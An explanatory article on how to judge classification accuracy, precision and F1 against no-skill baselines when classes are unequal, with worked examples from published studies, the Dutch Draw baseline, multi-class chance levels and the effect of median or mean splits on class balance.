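# Interpreting classification accuracy when classes are unequal or made by splitting a score near its median

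## What does an accuracy figure have to be compared with?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Accuracy is the share of cases that it assigns to the right class. Even a rule that ignores all information about the cases gets some of them right, and how many depends on how common each class is in the data. An accuracy figure therefore needs to be compared with the score that a method without skill would reach on the same data.

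Readers need to know how common each class is to tell whether a model with 70% accuracy on a two-class task has learned anything. If the classes are equally common, a coin toss gets about 50% right, so the model is about 20 points better. If one class holds 70% of the cases, predicting that class every time matches the model's accuracy. If the larger class holds 80%, predicting it every time beats the model by 10 points.

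### One hundred cases

Take 100 cases, of which 30 belong to the class that interests the researchers, by convention the positive class, and 70 to the negative class. A classifier labels 36 of the cases positive and is right about 18 of them. The confusion matrix sets the true classes against the predicted ones:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 18 (true positives) | 12 (false negatives) | 30 |
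| Truly negative | 18 (false positives) | 52 (true negatives) | 70 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts. The last column below gives the same ratios for a rule that answers "negative" every time.

| Measure | Meaning | This classifier | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct predictions among all cases | 70/100 = 70% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Precision | correct ones among the positive predictions | 18/36 = 50% | 0/0, undefined |
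| Recall, or sensitivity | true positive cases predicted positive | 18/30 = 60% | 0/30 = 0% |
| Specificity | true negative cases predicted negative | 52/70 = 74.3% | 70/70 = 100% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.545 | 0 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values it averages, and F1 always refers to one chosen class, here the positive one. When precision is undefined, software assigns a result by convention. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reports that the library scikit-learn returned 0, 1 or "not a number" for identical predictions, depending on one setting.

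Prevalence, written π, is the share of cases that truly belong to the positive class, here 0.30. Class balance refers to the shares of all the classes, here 30/70. A no-skill classifier is a rule whose predictions do not depend on the case, and its expected score on a measure is a chance level of that measure. On these 100 cases, a coin toss has an expected accuracy of 50% and always predicting negative has an accuracy of 70%, so "chance" is ambiguous unless the rule is named. The no-skill rule with the highest expected accuracy always predicts the larger class. Its accuracy, called the majority baseline, equals that class's share.

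Some papers report such baselines next to their results. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a study of language models trained on protein sequences, includes a "dummy" that always predicts the most frequent label in the training data, and scores it on the same measures as the models. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a benchmark of how models recognise emotion in speech, gives three baselines: the accuracy of guessing all emotions equally often, of always naming the most frequent emotion, and of guessing each emotion as often as the tested model names it. The third is useful when a model overuses one answer, because any accuracy above that baseline must come from matching answers to recordings.

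In the example, the classifier and the always-negative rule tie at 70% because the classifier has 18 true positives and 18 false positives. Compared with answering "negative" every time, a classifier gains one correct answer for each true positive and loses one for each false positive. It therefore beats the always-negative rule on accuracy only when more than half of its positive predictions are correct, which means its precision is above 50%.

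The classifier that ties the majority baseline has still learned something. It labels 60% of the actual positives as positive but only 26% of the actual negatives, whereas a no-skill rule would label both groups positive at the same expected rate. So a model whose accuracy only matches the majority baseline may still have some skill that its accuracy doesn't show.

In *The Accuracy Paradox*, Ahmad and Mehmood (2026) predicted which of six enzyme classes each of 14,096 chemical compounds belongs to, treating every class as a separate yes-or-no question. For the hydrolases, 31.31% of the compounds were positive. The model's accuracy was 69.20%, and answering "no" every time would have given 68.69%. The model correctly identified only 721 of the positives (16%) and wrongly answered "yes" for about 650 other compounds, so it gained only about 70 correct answers over that baseline. Its average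 accuracy over the six classes was 77.16%, while the average of the six majority baselines, worked out from the class counts, is 76.35%. Yet when the model scored a random hydrolase compound and a random other compound, it gave the hydrolase compound the higher score about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Ahmad and Mehmood blame the prediction cut, the score above which the model answers "yes". They had left it at the default of 0.5, which few of the model's scores for the rarer classes exceeded.

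### Accuracy as a weighted average

The dependence on class balance follows from one identity, which Baygin and colleagues give alongside the definition of accuracy:

A = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

The first term is the share of all cases that are true positives, and the second is the share that are true negatives. For the 100 cases, accuracy is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.743 = 0.18 + 0.52 = 0.70. Accuracy is thus the average of the success rates in the two classes, weighted by each class's share of the cases. *Evaluation* (Powers, 2020) also describes it as a prevalence-weighted average.

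Now keep the classifier exactly as it is, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 74.3%, and change only the mix of cases:

| Prevalence (π) | Accuracy of the classifier | Majority baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72.9% | 90% | −17.1 points |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 67.1% | 50% | +17.1 points |
| 0.70 | 64.3% | 70% | −5.7 points |

Accuracy is lower at a prevalence of one half than at one tenth because the classifier recognises negatives better than positives, and there are fewer negatives at one half. The majority baseline falls much more than accuracy does. A reader who compared only the accuracies would conclude that the classifier did best on the 10% dataset, although that is where it falls furthest below the baseline. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, accuracy does not change with prevalence, but the baseline still does.

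The identity also gives the always-negative rule its score: with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, A = 1 − π.

The algebra is valid, but it assumes that the two rates stay the same when the class mix changes, which is doubtful in practice. Baygin and colleagues warn that in real data the scores within each class rarely keep the same distribution when prevalence changes, since the kinds of case and the conditions of measurement may change too. For example, a hospital's patients may differ from the general population in how severe their illnesses are, as well as in how many of them are ill. For this reason, *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) separates the overall accuracy of a test used to screen a population from that of a test used to reach a diagnosis in the clinic.

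Differences in class balance can also distort comparisons between datasets within one paper. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) reports on classifiers for several languages written from right to left. The Persian classifier reached an accuracy of 0.738 and the Hebrew one 0.684, a gap of about five percentage points. Always naming the larger class would have scored 0.558 for Persian and 0.658 for Hebrew, so the Persian classifier was 18 points above this majority baseline and the Hebrew one less than 3. The Hebrew classifier is more useful than that small margin suggests, because training weighted the classes equally, which sacrifices some accuracy on the larger class to find more of the smaller one. Its macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, was 0.702, compared with 0.397 for the majority baseline.

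### Rare events and researchers' cuts

Classes can be unequal in a dataset because they are unequal in the population. Days with tornadoes are rarer than days without them, and most borrowers repay. Powers treats prevalence in such cases as outside the experimenter's control.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the best-known case. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions favoured tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were right. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, without any study of the weather. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, so he gained 28 correct forecasts and lost 72 compared with always forecasting "no tornado", which accounts for the 1.6-point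 gap.

Gilbert argued that Finley had treated forecasting a tornado and forecasting none as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare. He did not conclude that Finley had no skill. He asked how many hits "random prognostication" would have produced, given 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes in 2,803 occasions. The answer is about two, and Finley had 28. Finley's forecasts therefore showed some skill, even though always forecasting no tornado would have been more accurate.

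High accuracy can also hide weak prediction in banking data. In *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026), four standard models for predicting loan defaults reached accuracies of 87–92% on two datasets, but on one of these datasets three of the four never predicted a default. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) found accuracies of 0.815 on credit-card defaults and 0.903 on a bank's marketing calls, but correlations between true and predicted labels of only 0.385 and 0.446. Liu and colleagues wrote partly to warn about this problem, but their summary table of the datasets gives the numbers of cases, features and classes and not the class shares, so a reader cannot get the majority baselines from it.

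Other classes exist only because a researcher split a numerical score in two. To create the class "high arousal", for example, the researcher takes arousal ratings and chooses a label cut, the threshold that turns ratings into true classes. The class balance, and therefore the baseline, depends partly on that choice.

In research on recognising emotion from brain signals, the choice of cutoff can change the majority baseline by more than ten percentage points. Many studies use DEAP, a public dataset in which people watched music videos and rated their own feelings from 1 to 9, including valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how strongly it stirred them). According to *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, 56.5% of the valence ratings count as high if ratings up to 5 are low, and 72.2% if only ratings up to 4 are low. The same change in cutoff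 raises the majority baseline for arousal from 58.9% to 71.25%. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) puts the average majority share for arousal at 64%. An accuracy of 65% for "arousal on DEAP" could therefore be about six points above the baseline, one point above it or six points below it, depending on the cutoff and how the researchers calculated the majority share.

The baseline can also differ between two ratings from the same dataset. *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (2026) compares one system's published accuracies on another emotion dataset, DREAMER, with the majority shares there. The system classified arousal from brain signals with 79.83% accuracy and valence with 64.73%. The majority shares were 72.5% and 61.1%, so the gains were 7.33 and 3.63 points, and most of the 15-point difference in accuracy came from the baselines. Readers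 often have no other measure to use. Among the studies of DEAP's pulse and breathing signals that *Seismocardiography for Emotion Recognition* (2024) surveys, 39% reported accuracy alone.

### The accuracy paradox and its usual cure

Machine-learning writers use the term "accuracy paradox" for cases in which a trivial rule has higher accuracy than a useful model. Bruckhaus (2006) argued in *The Accuracy Paradox*, a note for practitioners, that a highly accurate model is often trivially easy to build and that the less accurate of two models may be the more valuable. Baygin and colleagues construct an example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A screening model correctly identifies 80 of the positives and produces 495 false alarms, so its accuracy is 94.9%, compared with 99.0% for a rule that labels every case negative.

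Always predicting the majority class can give higher accuracy than using a classifier. Whether that is a paradox depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed positive and a false alarm do equal harm, the rule with fewer errors is the better one to use. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) makes this point with a classifier that finds 15 of 20 positives and mislabels 30 of 80 negatives. Its accuracy is 65%, against 80% for always answering "negative". The paper argues that predicting only the majority class is not in itself a fault. With a heavier weight on missed positives, the scores become about 71% for the classifier and 30% for always answering "negative". The relative harm of the errors determines which rule to use, but not whether a model has learned anything from the cases, which is what most research papers use accuracy to show.

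Bruckhaus recommended precision and recall instead, and many have done so since. Both measures expose a rule that never finds a positive, but their chance levels also vary. A rule that always answers "positive" has a recall of 100%. Its precision equals the prevalence, as does the expected precision of any no-skill rule that makes positive predictions. Precision also changes with prevalence when a classifier has skill. Baygin and colleagues found that, with sensitivity fixed at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, precision fell from 0.889 at a prevalence of one half to 0.008 at one in a thousand. In 1884, Gilbert had noticed a similar weakness in a ratio he devised to leave out correct "no tornado" forecasts. He wrote that the ratio was larger when the phenomenon was more frequent.

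When the positive class is the larger one, precision, recall and F1 can overstate a model's performance as much as accuracy does. In Ahmad and Mehmood's data, the transferase class made up 80.09% of the compounds, and the model predicted "yes" for all but one compound. Its precision was 0.80, its recall 1.00 and its F1 0.89.

Language models used as annotators raise the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could mark which words in the speech of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, were intelligible, accurate and relevant to a picture. Given worked examples, three models reached mean F1 scores between 0.776 and 0.817. The paper reports that 65.5% of words met all three criteria, though its counts, 1,191 of 1,893, come to 62.9%. Marking every word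 as meeting the criteria would give an F1 of about 0.79 if the share is 65.5%, or 0.77 if it is 62.9%.

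## What do accuracy, precision and F1 come to without any skill?

Marking every word in the aphasia transcripts as meeting the criteria takes no skill but gives an F1 of almost 0.8. Like accuracy, F1 has a chance level that depends on prevalence. One short calculation gives the chance levels of accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for every no-skill classifier.

### The formulas

Suppose that a no-skill classifier labels a share q of all cases positive. With q = 0 it always answers "negative", with q = 1 it always answers "positive", and with q = 0.5 it tosses a coin. Since its predictions do not depend on the case, on average it labels the same share q of the actual positives and of the actual negatives positive. The expected confusion matrix, in shares of all cases, is therefore:

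| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | πq | π(1 − q) | π |
| Truly negative | (1 − π)q | (1 − π)(1 − q) | 1 − π |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

Accuracy is the sum of the true positives and the true negatives:

Expected accuracy = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

Precision is the true positives divided by all positive predictions, πq / q, which equals π. Recall is the true positives divided by all actual positives, πq / π, which equals q. Without skill, then, precision depends only on the data and recall only on the rule. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

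Expected F1 = 2πq / (π + q)

At q = 0, where precision is undefined, F1 is 0 by convention.

The classifier in the earlier example labelled 36 of 100 cases positive, when 30 were actually positive. Picking 36 of those cases at random would give an expected accuracy of 55.6%, a precision of 30%, a recall of 36% and an F1 of 0.327. The classifier scored higher on all four measures, with an accuracy of 70%, a precision of 50%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 0.545.

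The formulas are exact for a rule that labels a fixed number of randomly chosen cases positive. If the rule instead labels each case by a coin toss, the number of positive predictions varies and the expected F1 is slightly lower. With 100 cases and a prevalence of 0.3, the difference is about 0.001. The score from a single run can differ from the expected value by much more, especially in a small dataset.

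### Three guessers at four class balances

Papers usually compare their models with one of three guessers. The first always gives the same answer, which is the larger class if the measure is accuracy and "positive" if it is F1. The second tosses a coin. The third, the proportional guesser, answers "positive" as often as positives occur, so q = π. Its expected accuracy is π² + (1 − π)², and its expected F1 is π, because its precision and recall both equal π.

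| Prevalence (π) | Accuracy: majority | Accuracy: coin | Accuracy: proportional | F1: all-positive | F1: coin | F1: proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The three guessers have the same expected accuracy only when the classes are equal. Expected accuracy is a straight line in q with a slope of 2π − 1, so guessing positive more often lowers it when positives are the minority and raises it when they are the majority. The majority baseline, which always guesses the larger class, is therefore the highest chance level for accuracy. At π = 0.5 the line is flat, and every no-skill classifier has an expected accuracy of 50%.

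The choice of guesser matters most when the classes are very unequal. At a prevalence of 0.1, a model with 85% accuracy is 35 points above a coin flip and 3 points above the proportional guesser, but 5 points below the majority baseline.

Different ways of guessing get different F1 scores even when the classes are equal. Answering "positive" every time scores 0.67, while a coin toss scores 0.50, which many readers take as the chance level. A model with an F1 of 0.60 on balanced data therefore beats the coin toss but not the all-positive rule. When 70% of cases are positive, the all-positive rule scores 0.82, so even an F1 of 0.80 falls short of it.

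At a prevalence of 0.3, always answering "negative" gives the best accuracy possible without skill but the worst F1. A paper that reports both measures therefore needs a separate baseline for each.

### Why answering "positive" every time maximises F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that labeling every case positive gives the highest expected F1 of any rule that has no information about the cases. They consider an "uninformative" classifier, which gives every case the same score, so the only decision is how many cases to label positive.

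Let n be the number of cases, a the number of actual positives and c the number of positive predictions. In terms of counts, F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum a + c. Once c is fixed, this denominator is a constant, and only the number of true positives depends on luck. Each positive prediction is correct with probability a/n, so the expected number of true positives is c × a/n, and

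Expected F1 = 2c(a/n) / (a + c)

The derivative of this expression with respect to c is 2(a/n) × a / (a + c)². It is positive whenever the data contain at least one actual positive. Expected F1 therefore rises with every additional positive prediction and is highest when c = n. It then equals 2a / (a + n), or, after dividing by n,

Expected F1 of the all-positive rule = 2π / (1 + π)

A guesser's expected precision is π, the share of cases that are positive, however many cases it labels positive, so it can raise its recall to 100% without losing precision. A skilled classifier usually loses precision as it labels more cases positive, because it starts with the cases that look most likely to be positive.

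Another result in the same paper leads to the same rule. Lipton and colleagues show that if a model's scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of cases scored 0.3 are positive and so on, the cut that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. An uninformative calibrated model gives every case the score π. Half the all-positive F1 is π / (1 + π), which is below π, so every case passes the cut and is predicted positive.

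This cut also makes the prediction for one case depend on the scores of the others. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% chance of being positive. If that is the highest score in its batch, the F1-maximising rule labels the case positive. If every other case in a large batch has a score of 0.5, the best expected F1 is close to 2/3, so the cut is about 1/3 and the rule labels the same case negative.

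### Swapping the positive class

Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" changes F1 but not accuracy. It also changes F1's chance level, because the prevalence goes from π to 1 − π. For the 100 cases, predicting positive every time gives an F1 of 0.46 if the 30 cases are the positive class and 0.82 if the 70 are.

| Class treated as positive | Classifier's F1 | All-positive F1 | Difference |
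|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 cases | 0.545 | 0.462 | +0.084 |
| The 70 cases | 0.776 | 0.824 | −0.047 |

The two rows describe the same predictions, but the higher F1, 0.776, is below its baseline, while the lower one, 0.545, is above its baseline. A paper that reports the F1 of the more common class without a baseline can therefore make its results look stronger than they are. Lipton and colleagues see a further problem with this asymmetry between classes when both kinds of error are serious, and they cite a study that used F1 to evaluate the classification of tumours as benign or malignant.

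A classifier can have skill even when the difference is negative. Any rule that labels a share q of cases positive without skill has an expected recall of q, so a recall above q indicates skill. Beating the all-positive F1 requires a higher recall, above (π + q) / (1 + π). With the 70 cases as the positive class, the classifier labels 64% of cases positive. Its recall is 74.3%, which is above the 64% expected without skill but below the 78.8% needed to beat the all-positive F1. Many useful classifiers fall between these two thresholds when the positive class is common.

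### Macro-F1

Macro-F1 avoids the choice of a positive class by averaging the F1 scores of both. For a no-skill classifier, the F1 of the positive class is 2πq / (π + q). The F1 of the negative class has the same form, with 1 − π and 1 − q in place of π and q. Their average is:

Expected macro-F1 = πq / (π + q) + (1 − π)(1 − q) / (2 − π − q)

The highest macro-F1 a no-skill classifier can reach is 0.5, at every class balance. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean of the same two numbers. The F1 of the positive class is the harmonic mean of π and q, so it is at most (π + q) / 2. Likewise, the F1 of the negative class is at most (2 − π − q) / 2. These limits add up to 1, so macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is at most 0.5. A harmonic mean equals the ordinary mean only when its two numbers are equal, so the classifier reaches 0.5 only when q = π. Proportional guessing is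 therefore the best no-skill rule for macro-F1, although it is not the best for F1, or for accuracy unless the classes are equal.

| Prevalence (π) | Macro-F1: majority | Macro-F1: coin | Macro-F1: proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The majority rule always has a macro-F1 below 0.5, because its F1 is 0 for the class it never predicts, so it is too easy a baseline for this metric. On two equal classes, a model with a macro-F1 of 0.45 beats the majority rule by 0.12 but does worse than a coin toss. The Hebrew classifier in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* has a macro-F1 of 0.702, which is 0.31 above the majority rule but only 0.20 above the best no-skill rule.

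The limit of 0.5 depends on each case belonging to exactly one of the two classes and on the average covering both. In some tasks a case can have several labels, as when a library tags an article with all its topics. Each label is a separate yes-or-no question, and macro-F1 usually averages only the F1 scores for "yes". The best no-skill rule for each label is to answer "yes" every time, and a guesser can do this for all labels at once.

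Lipton and colleagues examined such a task, tagging biomedical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. When a model lacks the information to recognise a rare term, the threshold that maximises macro-F1 assigns that term to a great many articles, which they consider undesirable. They also dispute the common view that macro-F1 gives all labels equal weight. Guessing scores near 1 on a very common label, so a perfect model can gain little there, whereas guessing scores almost 0 on a rare label, so a perfect model can gain nearly a full point.

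### The Dutch Draw

Since each measure has its own best guesser, a researcher could make a model look good by comparing it with a weak one. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule that removes this choice. A "Dutch Draw classifier" labels a random share q of the cases positive and the rest negative. The Dutch Draw baseline for a measure is the best expected score over all values of q. Calculating it requires no training, only the number of cases and the number of positives.

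A classifier with no skill can label a random share q of cases positive, whatever the true share of positives, π. Choosing q to maximise the expected score gives the majority baseline for accuracy, π for precision (at any q above 0), and 2π / (1 + π) for F1, which comes from labelling every case positive. The baseline for recall is 1, which no model can beat, so van de Bijl and colleagues conclude that recall alone is not a reliable sign of overall performance. The expected scores for balanced accuracy, Youden's J, the MCC and Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) do not depend on q.

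They worked out the baselines for eight datasets from the UCI archive, a public collection that researchers often use to test classifiers:

| Dataset | Prevalence | Accuracy baseline | F1 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 0.117 | 0.883 | 0.209 |
| Occupancy Detection | 0.231 | 0.769 | 0.375 |
| Adult | 0.239 | 0.761 | 0.386 |
| Haberman's Survival | 0.265 | 0.735 | 0.419 |
| LSVT Voice Rehabilitation | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
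| Wisconsin Cancer | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.543 |
| Banknote Authentication | 0.445 | 0.555 | 0.616 |
| Cleveland Heart Disease | 0.459 | 0.541 | 0.629 |

The paper's text gives 0.629 as the F1 baseline for Bank Marketing, but that is the Cleveland value. Bank Marketing has a prevalence of 0.117, for which the formula gives 0.209, matching the paper's table.

Positives are the minority in all eight datasets, so the accuracy baseline falls and the F1 baseline rises from the top of the table to the bottom. On Bank Marketing, a model that scored 0.60 on both measures would be 28 points below the accuracy baseline and 39 points above the F1 baseline. On Cleveland Heart Disease, the same scores would be 6 points above the accuracy baseline and 3 points below the F1 baseline. Liu and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.903 on marketing data. If those data have the class shares listed for Bank Marketing,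 their model was only 2 points above the majority baseline.

For some measures, such as the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, the best value of q is well away from both ends. This mean is 0 for any rule that always gives the same answer. With ten cases, nine of them positive, the best Dutch Draw classifier for this measure labels only three cases positive, and its expected score is about 0.40.

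*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that the Dutch Draw is the best of all baselines that do not use the cases' features. The reason is easiest to see for measures that depend only on the four counts in the confusion matrix. If the cases come in random order, a rule that ignores their features can influence its expected score only through the number of cases it labels positive. It therefore does no better than a Dutch Draw classifier that labels the same number positive. If that number varies, the rule does no better than a mixture of Dutch Draw classifiers, and a mixture cannot have a higher expected score than the best classifier in it.

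van de Bijl and colleagues tested five common learning algorithms on the Cleveland data, where the task is to tell whether a patient has heart disease. They left all settings at their defaults. Two of the five, a decision tree and a method that copies the labels of the most similar patients, scored below the Dutch Draw baseline for F1. The paper treats such a result as a major warning sign and asks how much the model has learned at all. It also rejects the objection that the comparison is unfair to models that nobody tuned for F1, since the baseline is meant as a minimum.

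The warning is reasonable, but it shows less about whether a model has learned anything than the paper suggests. At a prevalence of 0.459, a model that labels 46% of patients positive needs a recall of about 63% to match the all-positive F1, while guessing at the same rate would give a recall of 46%. A model with a recall between those values has some skill but still scores below the all-positive F1. The test set was also only a tenth of 303 patients, so labelling one or two people differently could move a score above or below that F1.

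### Which guesser is the fair baseline?

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models recognise moral values in short texts. In one dataset, the models had to decide whether a rule of conduct involves "liberty", the protection of individual freedom against coercion. The share of positives was 0.1923. They derived the F1 of the proportional guesser, a random classifier that answers "positive" at that same rate. It is also 0.1923, which they call a fair baseline.

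At that prevalence the three guessers have these scores:

| Guesser | Share labelled positive (q) | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Coin | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| All-positive | 1.00 | 0.32 |

One argument for using the proportional guesser as the baseline is that its output resembles a real set of labels, with about the right number of positives. The all-positive rule gets its high F1 from a peculiarity of the measure, and nobody studying moral language would use a tool that labels every sentence as containing "liberty".

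But a coin toss beats the proportional guesser by almost nine points in this example. An F1 above the proportional guesser's 0.19 is not evidence of skill, since a model can reach it by answering "yes" too often, as language models used as annotators may well do. Answering "yes" to every item scores 2 / (1 + π) times as much as proportional guessing, where π is the prevalence, so it scores nearly twice as much when positives are rare. The absolute gap is largest, at 0.17, when the prevalence is about 0.41.

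The main result of Chen and colleagues still holds against the stricter baseline. They report that their language models did about as well on "liberty" as two smaller models trained on the same dataset. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), which introduced the dataset, gives F1 scores of 0.541 and 0.580 for the smaller models, both far above the baseline of 0.32.

Chen and colleagues note that their models surpass human annotators, whose F1 for "liberty" in *The Moral Integrity Corpus* was 0.321. Answering "liberty" for every rule would have scored 0.323, if the annotators judged rules with the same share of positives. Beating the annotators' F1 is then no harder than beating the F1 from always answering "liberty", even though the annotators look well above chance next to a baseline of 0.19.

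The annotators' F1 of 0.321 still does not show that they were guessing. A guesser would score that only by labelling about 97% of the rules "liberty". If the annotators used the label less often than that, their recall must have been higher than that of a guesser who used it equally often. If they applied it to 19% of the rules, for instance, their precision and recall would both have been about 32%, compared with 19% for guessing.

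So the right baseline depends on the claim that a paper makes:

- If the claim is that a model scores better on a measure than any method that ignores the cases, the baseline is the best no-skill score for that measure: the larger class for accuracy, all-positive for F1 and proportional guessing for macro-F1.
- If the claim is only that the model's answers have some relation to the truth, the baseline is a guesser with the same share of positive answers as the model. This is the idea behind the third baseline in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, which names each emotion as often as the tested model does.

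With two classes, comparing a model with a guesser at equal rates needs no simulation. A guesser's expected precision is the prevalence, π, at every rate, so a model with higher precision than that has some skill, unless the difference is due to luck in a finite sample. The classifier for the 100 cases has precision above the prevalence whichever class counts as positive, with 50% against 30% for one class and 81% against 70% for the other.

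A model that beats the best no-skill score also beats a random guesser that predicts the positive class as often as the model does, so the second comparison is needed only when the model fails the first. It then shows whether the model has learned something that does not raise its score enough under the chosen measure or prediction cut. The coin toss and the proportional guesser matter in these comparisons only when one of them is the best no-skill rule or matches the model's rate.

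The best guesser uses a little information about the test data that a model does not have. The accuracy baseline requires knowing only which class is larger, and the all-positive rule for F1 requires no knowledge of the data. The best rule for macro-F1 requires knowing the prevalence itself, as does the proportional guesser that Chen and colleagues call fair.

### More than two classes

With k classes, many readers expect chance accuracy to be 1/k, for example 20% with five classes. A guesser who names all classes equally often does have an expected accuracy of 1/k, whatever the class balance. But 1/k is the best no-skill accuracy only when all classes are equally common. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the shares of the classes, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of guesses that go to each, then

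Expected accuracy = π₁q₁ + π₂q₂ + … + πₖqₖ

The expected accuracy of guessing without skill is an average of the classes' shares of the data, weighted by how often each class is guessed, so it cannot exceed the largest share. Always guessing the most common class achieves that maximum.

*Detection of Topological Materials with Machine Learning* (Claussen, Bernevig and Regnault, 2020) sorts crystals into five categories by the behaviour of their electrons. Ordinary insulators make up 49.5% of the database, and the other categories 27%, 10%, 7% and 6.5%. Guessing each category equally often would be right 20% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the shares about 34%. The paper compares its model's accuracy of 90% with the 49.5% scored by always answering "ordinary insulator". The model's lead is therefore about 40 points, but would be 70 if the baseline were 1/k, or 20%.

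The value of 1/k also depends on how finely researchers divide the data. For much of their analysis, Claussen and colleagues merged the four smaller categories into two. That raises 1/k from 20% to 33% and the accuracy of proportional guessing from 34% to 40%. The majority baseline stays at 49.5% because the merger doesn't change the largest class.

With several classes, F1 depends on how researchers combine the class scores. If each case has exactly one true class and one predicted class, the proof for macro-F1 also applies. The F1 of each class is at most the ordinary mean of its share of the cases and its share of the guesses, so the average over k classes is at most 1/k. Proportional guessing reaches this limit, so 1/k is the best no-skill macro-F1 at every class balance. In the five-class crystal data it is 0.20, while always naming the largest class would give only 0.13.

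Some papers instead weight the F1 of each class by its share of the cases. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, use this weighted F1 to test models that recognise biased patterns of thought, such as overgeneralisation, in messages to therapists. They show that under proportional guessing the expected F1 of each class equals its share, so the chance level of the weighted F1 is the sum of the squared shares, π₁² + π₂² + … + πₖ². Simulated guesses closely matched the formula.

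The chance level can differ between two sets of labels for the same texts, as it does in Sharma and colleagues' data. There are eleven possible labels, ten patterns of thought and "no distortion", so 1/k is 0.09. In one version of the dataset, a model trained and tested on human labels had a weighted F1 of 0.384, and one trained and tested on GPT-4 labels had 0.559. The reported scores after correction for chance are 0.257 and 0.438, which imply chance levels of about 0.17 for the human labels and 0.22 for the GPT-4 labels. The GPT-4 labels were easier to guess because they were more concentrated in a few classes. The gap between the two models is about as large after the correction as before.

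Other ways of guessing can score higher on weighted F1 than proportional guessing. When two classes make up 90% and 10% of the cases, proportional guessing scores 0.82, while always guessing the larger class scores 0.85. When the shares are 70% and 30%, the best guessing strategy picks the larger class about 86% of the time and scores 0.60, compared with 0.58 for proportional guessing.

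## Why does cutting a score near its median or mean leave unequal classes?

When researchers create classes by splitting a score, the cut sets the prevalence and therefore the chance levels of accuracy and F1. The median is the middle value in a sorted list, but splitting there gives every no-skill classifier an expected accuracy of 50% only if half of the cases fall on each side.

Cutting a score at its median gives equal classes if no two cases share the median score and the median comes from the same cases being classified. One of these conditions often fails. Many studies also cut at the mean or at the midpoint of the answer scale, and neither has to be near the median.

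### Ties at the median

Questionnaire scores and ratings are usually whole numbers, and most people score near the middle. Many people can therefore have exactly the median score, and a single cut has to put all of them in the same class. Suppose that 100 people have these scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 9 | 21 | 32 | 23 | 10 | 3 |

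The median is 4, with 32 people below it, 32 on it and 36 above it. If "high" means above the median, 36 people are high and 64 are low. If it means at or above the median, 68 are high and 32 are low. Both rules split the same data at the median, but the larger class is "low" under the first and "high" under the second. The majority baseline is 64% under the first rule and 68% under the second, and the F1 for labelling everyone "high" rises from 0.53 to 0.81.

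Cutting at the mean also leaves the classes unequal. The mean here is 4.07, so everyone who scored 4 falls in the low class, and the high class has 36 people. If eight of the people who scored 5 had scored 4 instead, the mean would be 3.99. Everyone who scored 4 would then be in the high class, which would grow from 36 people to 68 even though no one's score had risen.

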